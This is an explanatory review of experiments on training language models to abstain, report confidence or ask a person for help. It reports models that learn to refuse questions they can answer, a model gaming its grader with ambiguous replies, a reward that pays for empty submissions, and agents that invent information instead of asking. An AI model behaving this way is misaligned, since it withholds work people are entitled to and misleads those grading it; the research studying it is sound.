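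Research on game-playing agents supports this part of the account. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, consider an agent that must walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. Descending is useless in the corridor, so training there makes the agent less likely to try it. Because the two situations share parameters, the agent also becomes less likely to descend at the staircase, before it has ever arrived there. They prove that the probability of descending can shrink exponentially under conditions similar to those of Che and colleagues. This requires overlap between situations, which they measured in trained networks.

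**Abstaining is a separate action with a fixed reward.** It ends the episode, so the developer never finds out whether the model would have been right. If the model had to answer every question, training could not lead it to abstain on everything.

### Why the reward looks healthy

In the 80/20 mixture, a model that answers everything earns −2.36 per question. If it answers a random tenth of the questions, it earns −0.24, and if it answers a hundredth, −0.02. As the model abstains more, its average reward climbs steeply and then flattens just below zero, much as it would in a successful run. The best policy, which answers only the easy questions, would earn +0.145.

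Che and colleagues prove that under their conditions the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the training time, so doubling the time about halves the remaining loss. The model keeps improving by answering less, but the improvement slows over time. Making the anchor weaker or stronger within the usual range hardly changes the timing.

Abstaining on everything need not be permanent. As training continues, the weight on the feature grows until the few questions the model still answers are mostly easy. Answering then earns points on average, and the model can start answering more often again. But this takes a long time because the weight grows only with the logarithm of training time. In one simulation, the average reward turned positive after about 11,500 units of training time. A deployed model that always takes its more probable option would have kept abstaining on everything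 until after 30,000 units.

In theory, a model could also escape by getting better at the task until answering everything no longer loses points. But a model that rarely answers gets little practice. Che and colleagues ran a simulation in which accuracy could improve. Accuracy needed to rise by 0.27, but it had risen by only 0.005 when the average reward turned positive.

### How group normalisation changes the penalty

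The 1/*t* result assumes training that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which removes the difference in size between the reward and the penalty when a group contains only one answer. This can happen once answers become rare, when a group of eight may contain seven abstentions and a single answer. If the answer is correct, its reward is 1, the group average is 0.125 and the answer's advantage is √7, or about +2.65. If it is wrong and loses 4.5 points, its advantage is about −2.65.

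The size of the penalty no longer matters. Right and wrong answers now have equal and opposite effects on training, as they would if a wrong answer lost 1 point. The threshold above which training makes answering more likely therefore falls from a 0.82 chance of being right to 0.5. On a question where *q* is 0.7, answering loses 0.65 points on average under the developer's rule, yet these groups train the model to answer it.

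When most groups contain several answers, training still pushes in the direction set by the intended threshold. For the question at 0.7, training makes answers rarer until there is about one per group, then starts to make them more common again. Che and colleagues show that a policy with a free parameter for each question would settle near one answer per group. How often it abstained on this question would then depend on the number of responses in a group, which developers choose mainly for cost and stability.

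Some training systems discard groups of responses with identical rewards and sample new groups until they get one with mixed rewards. This makes each update more informative but requires more sampling. Che and colleagues find that, for the same total number of sampled responses, it doesn't change the expected push towards abstaining.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports results that fit this account. The experiment trained a separate model for each of five abstention rewards, with the reward fixed at 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. When abstaining also earned −1, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9 the share of questions it answered dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further, up to 0, did not lower that share in regular steps. Normalisation probably explains part of this, because in a group of wrong answers and abstentions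 it makes a 0.1-point advantage for abstaining as large as a 1-point advantage.

Changing the abstention reward can also weaken the training signal from correct answers, because every response is compared with the same group average. Pan and colleagues tried an abstention reward that rose with the difficulty of the question. On hard questions, it raised the group average, so the few correct answers exceeded the average by less. Accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with a fixed abstention reward of 0.

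### Simulations and language models

Che and colleagues first simulated a mixture of questions with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The simulated model received a noisy signal of each question's type, and the signal was weak, medium or strong. With a penalty of 4.5, the best policy would have answered 3.5% of the questions when the signal was weak, 26% when it was medium and 47% when it was strong. After 10,000 units of training, the gate answered no questions in any of the three cases. With a penalty of 1, the average success probability of 0.55 was above the threshold, and the gate did not collapse.

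They then trained a four-parameter gate on top of a frozen language model, using answers graded in advance, to test the theory's prediction of the push at each answer rate. With normalisation, the push should shrink in proportion to the answer rate raised to the power 0.5, and the measured exponent was 0.507. The answer rate at which the penalty stops mattering should fall fourfold when the group size rises from 64 to 256, and it fell by a factor of 3.79. Below that rate, changing the penalty made no difference.

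The more demanding test was full training of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from Alibaba, on short factual questions from two public collections. On 80% of them, the model had a 0.15 to 0.35 chance of answering correctly, and on the rest it had at least a 0.9 chance. Its first token had to be either one symbol for answering or another for refusing, and a refusal ended the response. The researchers could therefore read the exact probability that the model would answer each question.

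The training used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation, so this normalisation could not explain any collapse.

On 500 held-out questions that the model answered well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to respond, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. For more than 430 of the 500 questions, the researchers could show with 95% confidence that its accuracy stayed above the threshold at every check.

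Che and colleagues identified the cause with an ablation, which means removing one ingredient and repeating the run. They switched off the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the anchor and the random choices. The median probability on the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check, again in all three runs. So the penalties on hard questions had caused the models to stop answering the easy ones. In the models that had stopped answering, the learning signal from the reward was exactly zero and the anchor's was below 0.0000000002, while the reward signal in a comparison run was 108.

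The single run at 7 billion parameters began differently, in that the untrained model, when allowed to abstain, answered only 51% of the questions it could get right. Its gate still collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. A developer who stopped at step 5,000 would have seen no sign of a recovery. The gate reopened between steps 6,310 and 7,943. At the end, the median probability of answering was 1.0 but the mean was 0.65, so the model still abstained on a substantial minority of answerable questions.

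The paired runs differ in only one respect, so these results are strong evidence about what causes collapse. They are weaker evidence about how often it happens elsewhere, because the researchers built the question mixture to satisfy their first condition.

### Reporting confidence instead of choosing silence

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The developer applies a threshold only at deployment, withholding answers whose *c* is below it. If the stakes change, the developer can move the threshold without retraining the model.

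The model's reported confidence, *c*, must be scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to an honest probability. Che and colleagues use the Brier rule, which scores 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 30% of the time, it does best on average by reporting 0.3. The gradient of the average score with respect to *c* is 2(*q* − *c*), where *q* is the model's chance of being right, so it is large whenever *c* is far from *q*, even when *c* is near 0. If a model reports no confidence in answers it gets right 90% of the time, training pushes its reported confidence up strongly, in a region where it would barely move the gate.

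Under the Brier rule alone, a model could raise its score on hard questions by becoming less accurate. A model that reports its confidence honestly scores 0.79 on average if it is right 30% of the time, 0.91 if it is right 10% of the time, and a perfect 1 if it is always wrong and reports zero confidence. The proposal therefore adds a bonus for correct answers, with a weight greater than 1. With a weight of 2, the three scores become 1.39, 1.11 and 1, so higher accuracy earns a higher score.

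Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained a 7-billion-parameter model in nearly this way, with a bonus of exactly 1. They prove that this bonus is large enough for the best policy to be both accurate and honest about its confidence. Che and colleagues object that training may not reach that policy, because with a bonus of 1 the push towards accuracy vanishes for a model that is always wrong and says so.

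On questions that require combining several passages, Damani and colleagues' model got 62.1% right, compared with 63.0% for a model given ordinary right-or-wrong training. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 for their model and 0.37 for the other.

In Che and colleagues' simulations, the confidence report led to answers on 3.4%, 25% and 44% of the questions at the three signal strengths, close to the best possible. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of questions above the cut-off rose from 47% to about 80% over three runs, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The single run with the larger model ended with 98% of questions above the cut-off and 94% accuracy.

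In another simulation, the Brier score was constant for every report below the threshold, so low reports gave no learning signal. Honest reporting still earned the best possible score, but the learned confidence settled at the threshold instead of at the true probability. A scoring rule that favours honesty therefore protects the model only if its learning signal never disappears.

Che and colleagues measured confidence by fitting a simple linear readout to the model's internal state as it processed the question, rather than relying on the model's words. Confidence that a model states in words may be harder to trust. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and a confidence, then let them commit to the answer or withdraw it. In four models that answered without extended reasoning, confidence on a labelled scale ranked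 a right answer above a wrong one 53% to 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. In nearly every comparison, this stated confidence predicted the later decision to commit better than it predicted correctness. Probabilities taken from the models' output ranked right answers above wrong ones more often, 62% to 80% of the time.

Kumaran had not trained the models to report honestly. Damani and colleagues show that such training helps, but on the multi-passage questions it raised the equivalent figure only from 54% to 69%. A model can judge its average accuracy correctly and still be poor at telling its good answers from its bad ones, which a cut-off requires it to do.

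### From abstaining to handing over

To extend the proof from a gate to whole responses, Che and colleagues assume that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters and that the gate has its own offset. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, meets neither assumption. The two trained Qwen models are ordinary transformers and still collapsed, which suggests that the mechanism applies more widely than the proof. The experiments tested only models from one family, which refused with a designated symbol rather than in their own words, on short factual questions graded by a program.

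Che and colleagues do not study agents that ask a person for help, so applying the theory to such agents is an inference, though a fairly direct one when a handover earns a fixed, guaranteed credit. If success earns 1, failure 0 and a handover 0.6, subtracting 0.6 from each reward and dividing by 0.4 gives 1, −1.5 and 0, which is an answer-or-abstain rule with a penalty of 1.5. The ten coding tasks would meet the first condition, because their average success probability of 0.54 is below 0.6. Even an agent that could tell the tasks apart might then stop attempting the five it nearly always completes.

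Normalisation would also shift the threshold for a smaller credit. With a credit of 0.4, the intended threshold is 0.4, but once attempts are rare, GRPO would again push it towards 0.5. The agent would then learn to hand over tasks with success probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, although the reward favours trying them.

The theory fits clarifying questions less well, because they have no fixed reward and the episode still tests whether the agent can do the work. Agents can also hand over a long task at any point, after learning more about it, whereas the theory's gate allows only one choice, before the answer begins.

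## Training experiments that reward "I don't know"

Researchers have tested safe credit most directly on factual questions, exam questions and maths problems, where abstaining takes a few words and a grader can check every answer. In four experiments, they set a reward for "I don't know" and used GRPO to train language models with it. The simplest setting gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This worked well in one experiment, but in another it led a model to abstain on everything.

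### TruthRL: a fixed reward that worked

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on questions from CRAG, a benchmark that supplies up to 50 web pages with each question. The prompt told the models to reason step by step and to answer "I don't know" if unsure. The researchers compared the three-way reward with a right-or-wrong reward that treated an abstention as an error. The table gives the percentages of CRAG test questions each model got right, got wrong and abstained on.

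| Training | Llama: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 | 49.0 / 38.4 / 12.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 53.7 / 45.3 / 1.0 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 | 50.4 / 17.3 / 32.3 |

The three-way reward lowered Llama's rate of correct answers by about 4 points and its rate of errors by 20 points. On a set of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with this reward abstained on 84.5% and got the rest wrong. Models trained only for accuracy gave wrong answers to nearly all the questions in that set.

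Abstention was much more common without the web pages. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several linked facts, Qwen's correct answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6% and its wrong answers from 77% to 5%. It abstained on the other 91%. The reward roughly favors this behavior, since its threshold is 0.5 and the untrained model was rarely right.

Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward for Llama. At −0.5, where the threshold is 0.25, the model got 57.7% right and 26.9% wrong, and abstained on 15.4%. At +0.5, where the threshold is 0.75, the figures were 50.5%, 15.8% and 33.7%. They conclude that 0 is the best value because it gives the highest score for right answers minus wrong ones. But that score counts an abstention as 0, as the winning reward does. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer, the model trained at +0.5 would score highest, with about 51.6 points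 against 49.2.

The same reward failed when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based checker. Llama then abstained on about 96% of the questions and got none right. They attribute this to the checker's poor handling of partly correct answers and subtle errors. A strict checker also makes answering look riskier than it is. If it accepts only 60% of correct answers, a model that gets a question right 80% of the time is rewarded for only 48% of its attempts, so abstaining scores better.

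### KARL: the same values and an "abstention trap"

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with short answers. The models had no web pages to consult and answered without written reasoning. With the fixed reward values of 1, −1 and 0, accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes tested. With 64 questions per update, the model soon abstained on every question, and learning stopped because every response earned the same reward.

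The finished fixed-reward models in their main comparison had not collapsed completely, but they abstained a great deal. These are the results on Natural Questions, in percentages:

| Training | Llama: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
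| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

Gao and colleagues trace the problem to groups of responses that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. They sampled eight responses to each question from the original models and found that most of the groups that could affect abstention had no correct answer. Training on such a group makes the model more likely to abstain whenever abstention earns a higher reward than a wrong answer. If a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, about two thirds of its groups of eight will contain no correct answer.

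The reward is meant to encourage abstention on those questions. Abstention becomes harmful when it spreads to questions the model can answer, as Che and colleagues predict for questions that share parameters. Some results suggest this happened. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions absent from the training data, the Llama model got 55.8% right before this training. After training with the fixed reward, it got 39.0% right and abstained on 57.0%.

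The remedy has two parts. The first is a reward for abstaining that depends on the group of eight responses. If at least one of them is correct, abstaining loses 1 point, just as a wrong answer does. If none is correct, abstaining earns 1 point.

The second part delays most of the pressure to abstain. In the first half of training, half the questions give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a group with only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect on the model. The second half of training uses the group-dependent reward on all questions. Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar benefit from letting a model practise before it had a guaranteed alternative.

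When the first stage used only the plain reward, Llama stopped abstaining altogether. It never started again, because it no longer produced any abstentions for the second stage to reward. Leaving out the plain reward reduced accuracy to 36.0%, slightly below that of the untrained model.

KARL kept more correct answers than the fixed reward on all four question sets, but it also made more errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the answers are scored. Gao and colleagues use a score that gives correct answers more weight as abstentions become more common, and KARL scores higher in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is Qwen on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the fixed reward scores 91.1 and KARL 89.4. *TruthRL* uses a different score, right answers minus wrong ones. On that score, the fixed reward does better than KARL for Qwen on Natural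 Questions, 6.8 to 2.1.

Gao and colleagues also found that models could avoid choosing between answering and abstaining. When a language model graded responses as correct, wrong or abstaining, training produced ambiguous replies, which the grader could count as correct if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they did not. The researchers closed this loophole by having a program search each response for phrases such as "I don't know" before the grader saw it.

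### What happens as the credit rises

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fixed the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and trained separate models with different rewards for abstaining. They started from two smaller models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. The medical questions came from MedMCQA, a collection of entrance-exam questions with four options each, and the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

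| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The increase in Granite's abstention rate from 7% to 78% is far too large for chance to explain.

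Jha and colleagues recommend moderate abstention rewards, from about −0.25 to 0.3. Within that range, one run barely changed Granite's behaviour and another left it answering nothing. Qwen did better, but a reward of 0.3 still reduced its right answers by about as much as its wrong ones, 17 points each.

For mathematics, the researchers used the MATH dataset, which contains competition problems with open-ended answers. Before training, the Granite model almost never abstained, even when the prompt allowed it. Training with an abstention reward of −0.25 raised its accuracy from 46% to 66% but produced no abstentions, because there were almost none for training to reinforce. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Granite on examples that gave "I don't know" as the answer to every question it had previously got wrong, then trained it with a range of abstention rewards.

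| Abstention reward | Threshold | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 0.025 | 25.2 | 69.4 | 5.4 |
| −0.90 | 0.05 | 24.6 | 68.8 | 6.6 |
| −0.80 | 0.10 | 32.4 | 60.0 | 7.6 |
| −0.75 | 0.125 | 29.0 | 58.6 | 12.4 |
| −0.60 | 0.20 | 25.2 | 48.8 | 26.0 |
| −0.50 | 0.25 | 21.3 | 33.7 | 44.4 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 81.2 |
| −0.10 | 0.45 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 92.3 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 96.1 |
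| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 98.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 98.2 |

They also tried −0.70, but the three percentages they give for it add up to 104.

A model's average success rate predicts fairly well how high the abstention reward must be before the model abstains much more often. With these rewards, answering and abstaining earn the same on average when the abstention reward is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the success rate. The untrained Granite model got 48% of its attempted medical questions right, so its break-even point is about −0.04, and its abstention rate jumped between −0.25 and 0. In mathematics, the fine-tuned model got about 27% of its attempts right when it rarely abstained, so its break-even point is about −0.47, close to where its abstentions rose fastest. Qwen's break-even point on the medical questions is 0.41, higher than any abstention reward the researchers tried. The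 same abstention reward of 0 can therefore encourage one model to abstain much more strongly than another on the same questions.

Fine-tuning also made the model much less accurate. Even when it almost never abstained, the fine-tuned model got only about a quarter of the maths problems right, compared with 66% for the model trained without this step. Another version, fine-tuned on examples with 30% of the answers replaced at random by "I don't know", got 35% right and 26% wrong at a reward of −0.5. Jha and colleagues point out that this version made half as many errors as the untrained model, with accuracy about 10 points lower. Compared with the model that reached 66%, however, it got 31 points fewer right and only 8 points fewer wrong.

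Developers who want a different balance usually have to train again. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that each fixed penalty produces a model suited to one assumption about how harmful an error is.

### Rewards that follow difficulty

In *TIAR*, Pan and colleagues object that the fixed values of 1, −1 and 0 set the same threshold of 0.5 for every question, however hard it is. They propose adjusting the incentive to abstain according to the model's measured success rate. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, that rate is one in six, or about 0.17.

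Pan and colleagues value an abstention at the loss it avoids minus the gain it gives up, which is (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. This is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. Using this value directly as the reward weakened the learning signal from correct answers, so they calculate the advantages from the fixed rewards and then add 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of each abstention.

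Their formula leaves the threshold at 0.5. An attempt is worth 2*p* − 1 on average and an abstention 1 − 2*p*, and the two are equal only at that point. The adjustment strengthens the incentive to abstain when *p* is below 0.5 and to answer when it is above.

The measured gains were small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, 31 sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. They report accuracy and abstention F1, a combined score that rises when a model catches unanswerable questions and falls when it abstains unnecessarily. For Llama, the adjustment gave a higher F1 than the fixed reward on 17 of the 31 sets. If the sets were independent, a method with no effect would do at least that well about a third of the time. Average accuracy was 72.6% with the adjustment and 72.7% with the fixed reward. Each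 result comes from a single training run.

A reward for abstaining that rises with difficulty could teach a model to avoid hard questions. In the group with one correct answer, the fixed rewards give the correct answer an advantage of about 2.1 and each abstention about 0.7. The adjustment in *TIAR* raises each abstention's advantage to about 1.4, so training reinforces the two abstentions together more strongly than the correct answer. Yet the correct answer shows that the model can sometimes solve the problem and might improve with practice. KARL's reward, by contrast, gives each abstention in this group a negative advantage of about −0.4, because one answer is correct.

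KARL's reward can still encourage avoidance once abstentions become common. If the other seven responses to a question are all attempts, abstaining earns more on average than attempting only when the chance of success is below about 0.2. If only one of the seven is an attempt, that threshold rises to 0.5. If all seven are abstentions, abstaining again is certain to earn 1 point and no attempt can earn more, so the model can keep earning the full reward for abstaining on a question it could answer. This may help explain why KARL's reward lowered accuracy when the researchers used it from the start.

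As a safeguard, Zhang and colleagues estimate their search agent's success rate on each question before training it to refuse, using a version trained without that option. The basic reward for refusing is 1 minus a scaled version of this estimate, so it does not rise if the agent stops attempting questions. They then lower the reward when the agent refuses too often and raise it when the agent refuses too rarely. An early estimate becomes outdated as the agent learns, and Wei and colleagues blame this for the disappointing results of a similar variant, which rewarded abstention on questions the original model had failed 256 times.

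Some evidence suggests that training on difficult questions need not teach a model to avoid answering. Gao and colleagues trained Llama with the full KARL method on questions it initially got right only about 10% of the time. It then answered 43.0% of the test questions correctly and abstained on 38.6%, much as it did after training on the usual mix. When they trained it on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. A model apparently needs to train on some questions beyond its ability in order to learn when to abstain.

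### Why TruthRL and KARL may disagree

Both experiments used the same two base models, the same learning rate and the same KL anchor strength. The KARL run that collapsed also used the same batch size, so these settings do not explain the different results. The likely explanations are the questions and how the models prepared their answers, but the researchers did not test these differences one at a time.

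The difficulty of the data is the best supported explanation. With web pages available, the untrained Llama model got more CRAG questions right than wrong, so it would have averaged +0.05 per question under the fixed reward. On Natural Questions, it would have averaged −0.17. Qwen would have averaged +0.11 on CRAG and −0.22 on Natural Questions. Answering every question therefore lost points in KARL's setting but not in TruthRL's. Che and colleagues identify such a loss as a necessary condition for collapse, and they suggest the same explanation for TruthRL's success. The failure with the rule-based checker also fits, because rejecting correct answers lowers the average reward.

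However, a negative average did not always lead models to abstain from every question. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, Llama still answered 46% of the questions after training with fixed rewards, and Qwen answered 17%.

Prior fine-tuning is a more speculative explanation. Gao and colleagues describe the model in their preliminary study as fine-tuned on Natural Questions, which may mean that it had supervised training before reinforcement learning, or may refer to the reinforcement learning itself. Earlier fine-tuning can change the result. In Jha and colleagues' medical experiment, at a reward of 0, Granite abstained on 78% of questions without fine-tuning but on only 7% after fine-tuning on its own mistakes.

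Written reasoning may also have helped TruthRL, whose models could work through the evidence before deciding whether to answer, while KARL's had to respond at once. Training length may also have mattered. If Wei and colleagues used the same 656 questions as Pan and colleagues, each pass through the data took only about 10 updates, compared with 300 for KARL at the same batch size. But KARL's collapse came early, so its longer training probably doesn't fully explain it.

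### What question answering leaves out

In all four experiments, nobody receives the question after the model abstains, so the scores don't depend on whether someone else would have to answer it. On BioASQ, the Llama model trained with the fixed reward would leave 570 of every 1,000 questions unanswered, compared with 3 for the untrained model. This could be a heavy burden if a specialist had to answer them, but it would matter very little if nobody needed the answers.

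Davidov and colleagues describe a fixed abstention reward as both the value of the fallback and a way to control how often the model abstains. These experiments have no fallback, so the reward only controls the abstention rate. A reward that produces a convenient abstention rate in a quiz is of little help to a developer deciding how much credit a coding agent should get for returning a task to an engineer.

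The model also gets no reply when it says "I don't know", so saying it cannot improve its chance of answering the same question. An agent that asks what a parser should return, by contrast, can use the reply to finish the repair. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their single-turn tests leave out clarifying questions, requests for context and partial answers. A model trained on these rewards learns when to give up but doesn't practice working out what to ask or using the answer.

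## Training experiments in which the agent can ask a person

Between December 2025 and October 2026, several research groups published experiments that trained agents to ask a person questions during a task and then use the answers. The agents received no separate reward for handing a task over, so they had little reason to ask questions just to avoid the task. But rewarding questions might teach an agent to ask too many.

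### How HiL-Bench scores questions

HiL-Bench, the benchmark with planted blockers, contains 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in database queries. The agent can ask the simulated colleague a question at any point through a tool called ask_human. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, generates the colleague's answers.

A question can match only one blocker, so an agent facing four blockers has to ask at least four questions. The tool also rejects broad questions, such as a general request for more detail, even when they are on the right topic. In a validation test, it wrongly rejected about one in eleven relevant questions.

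Agents discover most blockers only after they start work. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the ask_human tool, but no way to inspect the database. It resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 63% when it could explore the database. An agent therefore cannot rely on a few opening questions, because it has to do part of the task to find out what to ask.

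The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker) and recall (the share of blockers that the agent resolves).

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent asks fifty questions on a task with five blockers and resolves four of them, its recall is 80%. Only four of the fifty questions were useful, so its precision is 8%. Ask-F1 stays close to the lower of the two figures, so the agent scores 14.5%, compared with 44% under an ordinary average. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with four questions would score 89%.

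### Too few questions, and many of the wrong ones

The May 2026 version of the benchmark paper ranks ten models. Each model had three tries at each task, and the percentages below combine the two kinds of task.

| Model | Tasks solved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27 | 36 | 50 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 40 | 49 | 44 |
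| GLM-5.1 | 21 | 23 | 42 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 39 | 48 | 43 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15 | 62 | 29 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 53 | 25 | 34 |
| Grok 4.20 | 8 | 19 | 28 | 23 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 7 | 41 | 12 | 19 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 | 56 | 18 | 28 |

Even GPT-5.5 left almost half of the blockers unresolved. At that rate, an agent would fail most tasks, because a correct result requires resolving every blocker. If an agent had an independent 53% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in 8% of its tries. Given three tries per task, it would resolve all four at least once on 22% of tasks.

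Some models asked very few questions. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 1.0 question per database task and 1.5 per software task, although the tasks contained about 4 and 3.6 blockers respectively. On a typical task, it asked too few questions to resolve every blocker, even if it chose them well.

Other models asked too many questions that didn't address a blocker. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6 questions per database task, and nearly two thirds of them didn't address one. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.7 per software task, and about three quarters didn't. Both models still left many blockers unresolved, so they also asked too little about them.

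The records of failed runs show what agents did instead of asking. In one database task, GPT-5.4 built its query on a column for economic resilience, even though the documentation stated that the column did not exist. Trinh and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer. They found this in 45% of its "alignment" failures, the category for pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. That figure comes from only 20 database runs in which the model had no way to ask. With ask_human available, the share was 40%, again out of 20.

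### What stronger instructions can do

Those results come from one harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs its actions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests in harnesses used for everyday coding, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. With default settings, the agents still asked very few questions, even though most of these harnesses include a tool for asking the user. Some of the harnesses discourage or block questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code.

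The researchers then added their own version of ask_human and instructions on when and how to ask. The strongest instructions said that the agent must ask or it would fail the task, and that it must not rely on answers the code merely implied. Under these instructions, Codex asked 4.7 questions per try, up from 0.5, and solved 53% of the tasks, up from 7%. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per try and solved 12%, up from 3%. The best instructions the researchers found for Claude Code raised that to 15%.

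GPT-5.5 evidently had much of the skill needed to phrase a useful question but did not use it under its default settings. The result is weaker evidence about whether such instructions are wise in general, because every HiL-Bench task contains at least three blockers, so an agent that always asks something is never wrong to ask. Given a complete specification, the same agent would ask the engineer about matters that the code already settles. The benchmark's precision score penalises irrelevant questions, but the benchmark has no complete tasks on which to count them.

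### The HiL-Bench training reward

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, to ask better questions. They trained it separately on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks. Ask-F1 is a sparse training signal because it gives only one number at the end of a run, so they replaced it with a two-part reward.

The first part of the reward scores each question as the agent asks it. A question that targets an unresolved blocker earns 0.3. An irrelevant question, or one about a blocker the agent has already resolved, loses 0.1. The second part, added at the end of the run, is the share of the task's blockers that the agent found. On a task with four blockers, each useful question is worth 0.3 plus 0.25, or 0.55.

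| Behaviour on a task with four blockers | Reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Finds two blockers, no irrelevant questions | 1.1 | 67% |
| Finds all four, no irrelevant questions | 2.2 | 100% |
| Finds all four, ten irrelevant questions | 1.2 | 44% |
| Finds all four, thirty irrelevant questions | −0.8 | 21% |

The reward penalizes over-asking less than Ask-F1, the score it replaces. An agent that finds two of four blockers without wasting a question scores higher on Ask-F1 than one that finds all four and wastes ten, but the second agent scores slightly higher on the reward. There is a good argument for the reward's ranking, since only the second agent has the facts it needs to finish. But the penalty for a wasted question is small. With four blockers left to find, a question is worth asking whenever its chance of finding one exceeds 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%. An agent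 that followed this rule could ask an engineer five or more useless questions for every useful one.

An agent cannot earn more by repeating a question that worked, because asking it a second time loses 0.1. The fifty questions in the earlier example would earn −2.6, which is worse than asking nothing.

As a further safeguard against an agent that never asks, the researchers describe a gate that sets the final reward to zero unless the agent has found at least one blocker. As they define the reward, the gate changes nothing, because the final reward depends on the share of blockers found, which is already zero for an agent that has found none. The incentive to ask comes instead from the points an agent earns for useful questions and misses by staying silent.

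Asking a question in this design does not end the task, and the agent gets no bonus for giving up. But the reward has no term for completing the task either, so an agent that finds all four blockers and then submits an empty file gets a reward of 2.2, the same as one that submits a perfect solution. The empty file would be a failure under the benchmark's pass rate, but it would not lower the training reward.

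*HiL-Bench*, a summary of the work by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), reports that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and that pass rates rose too. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Pass rates most likely rose because the model could already do much of the work once it had the facts.

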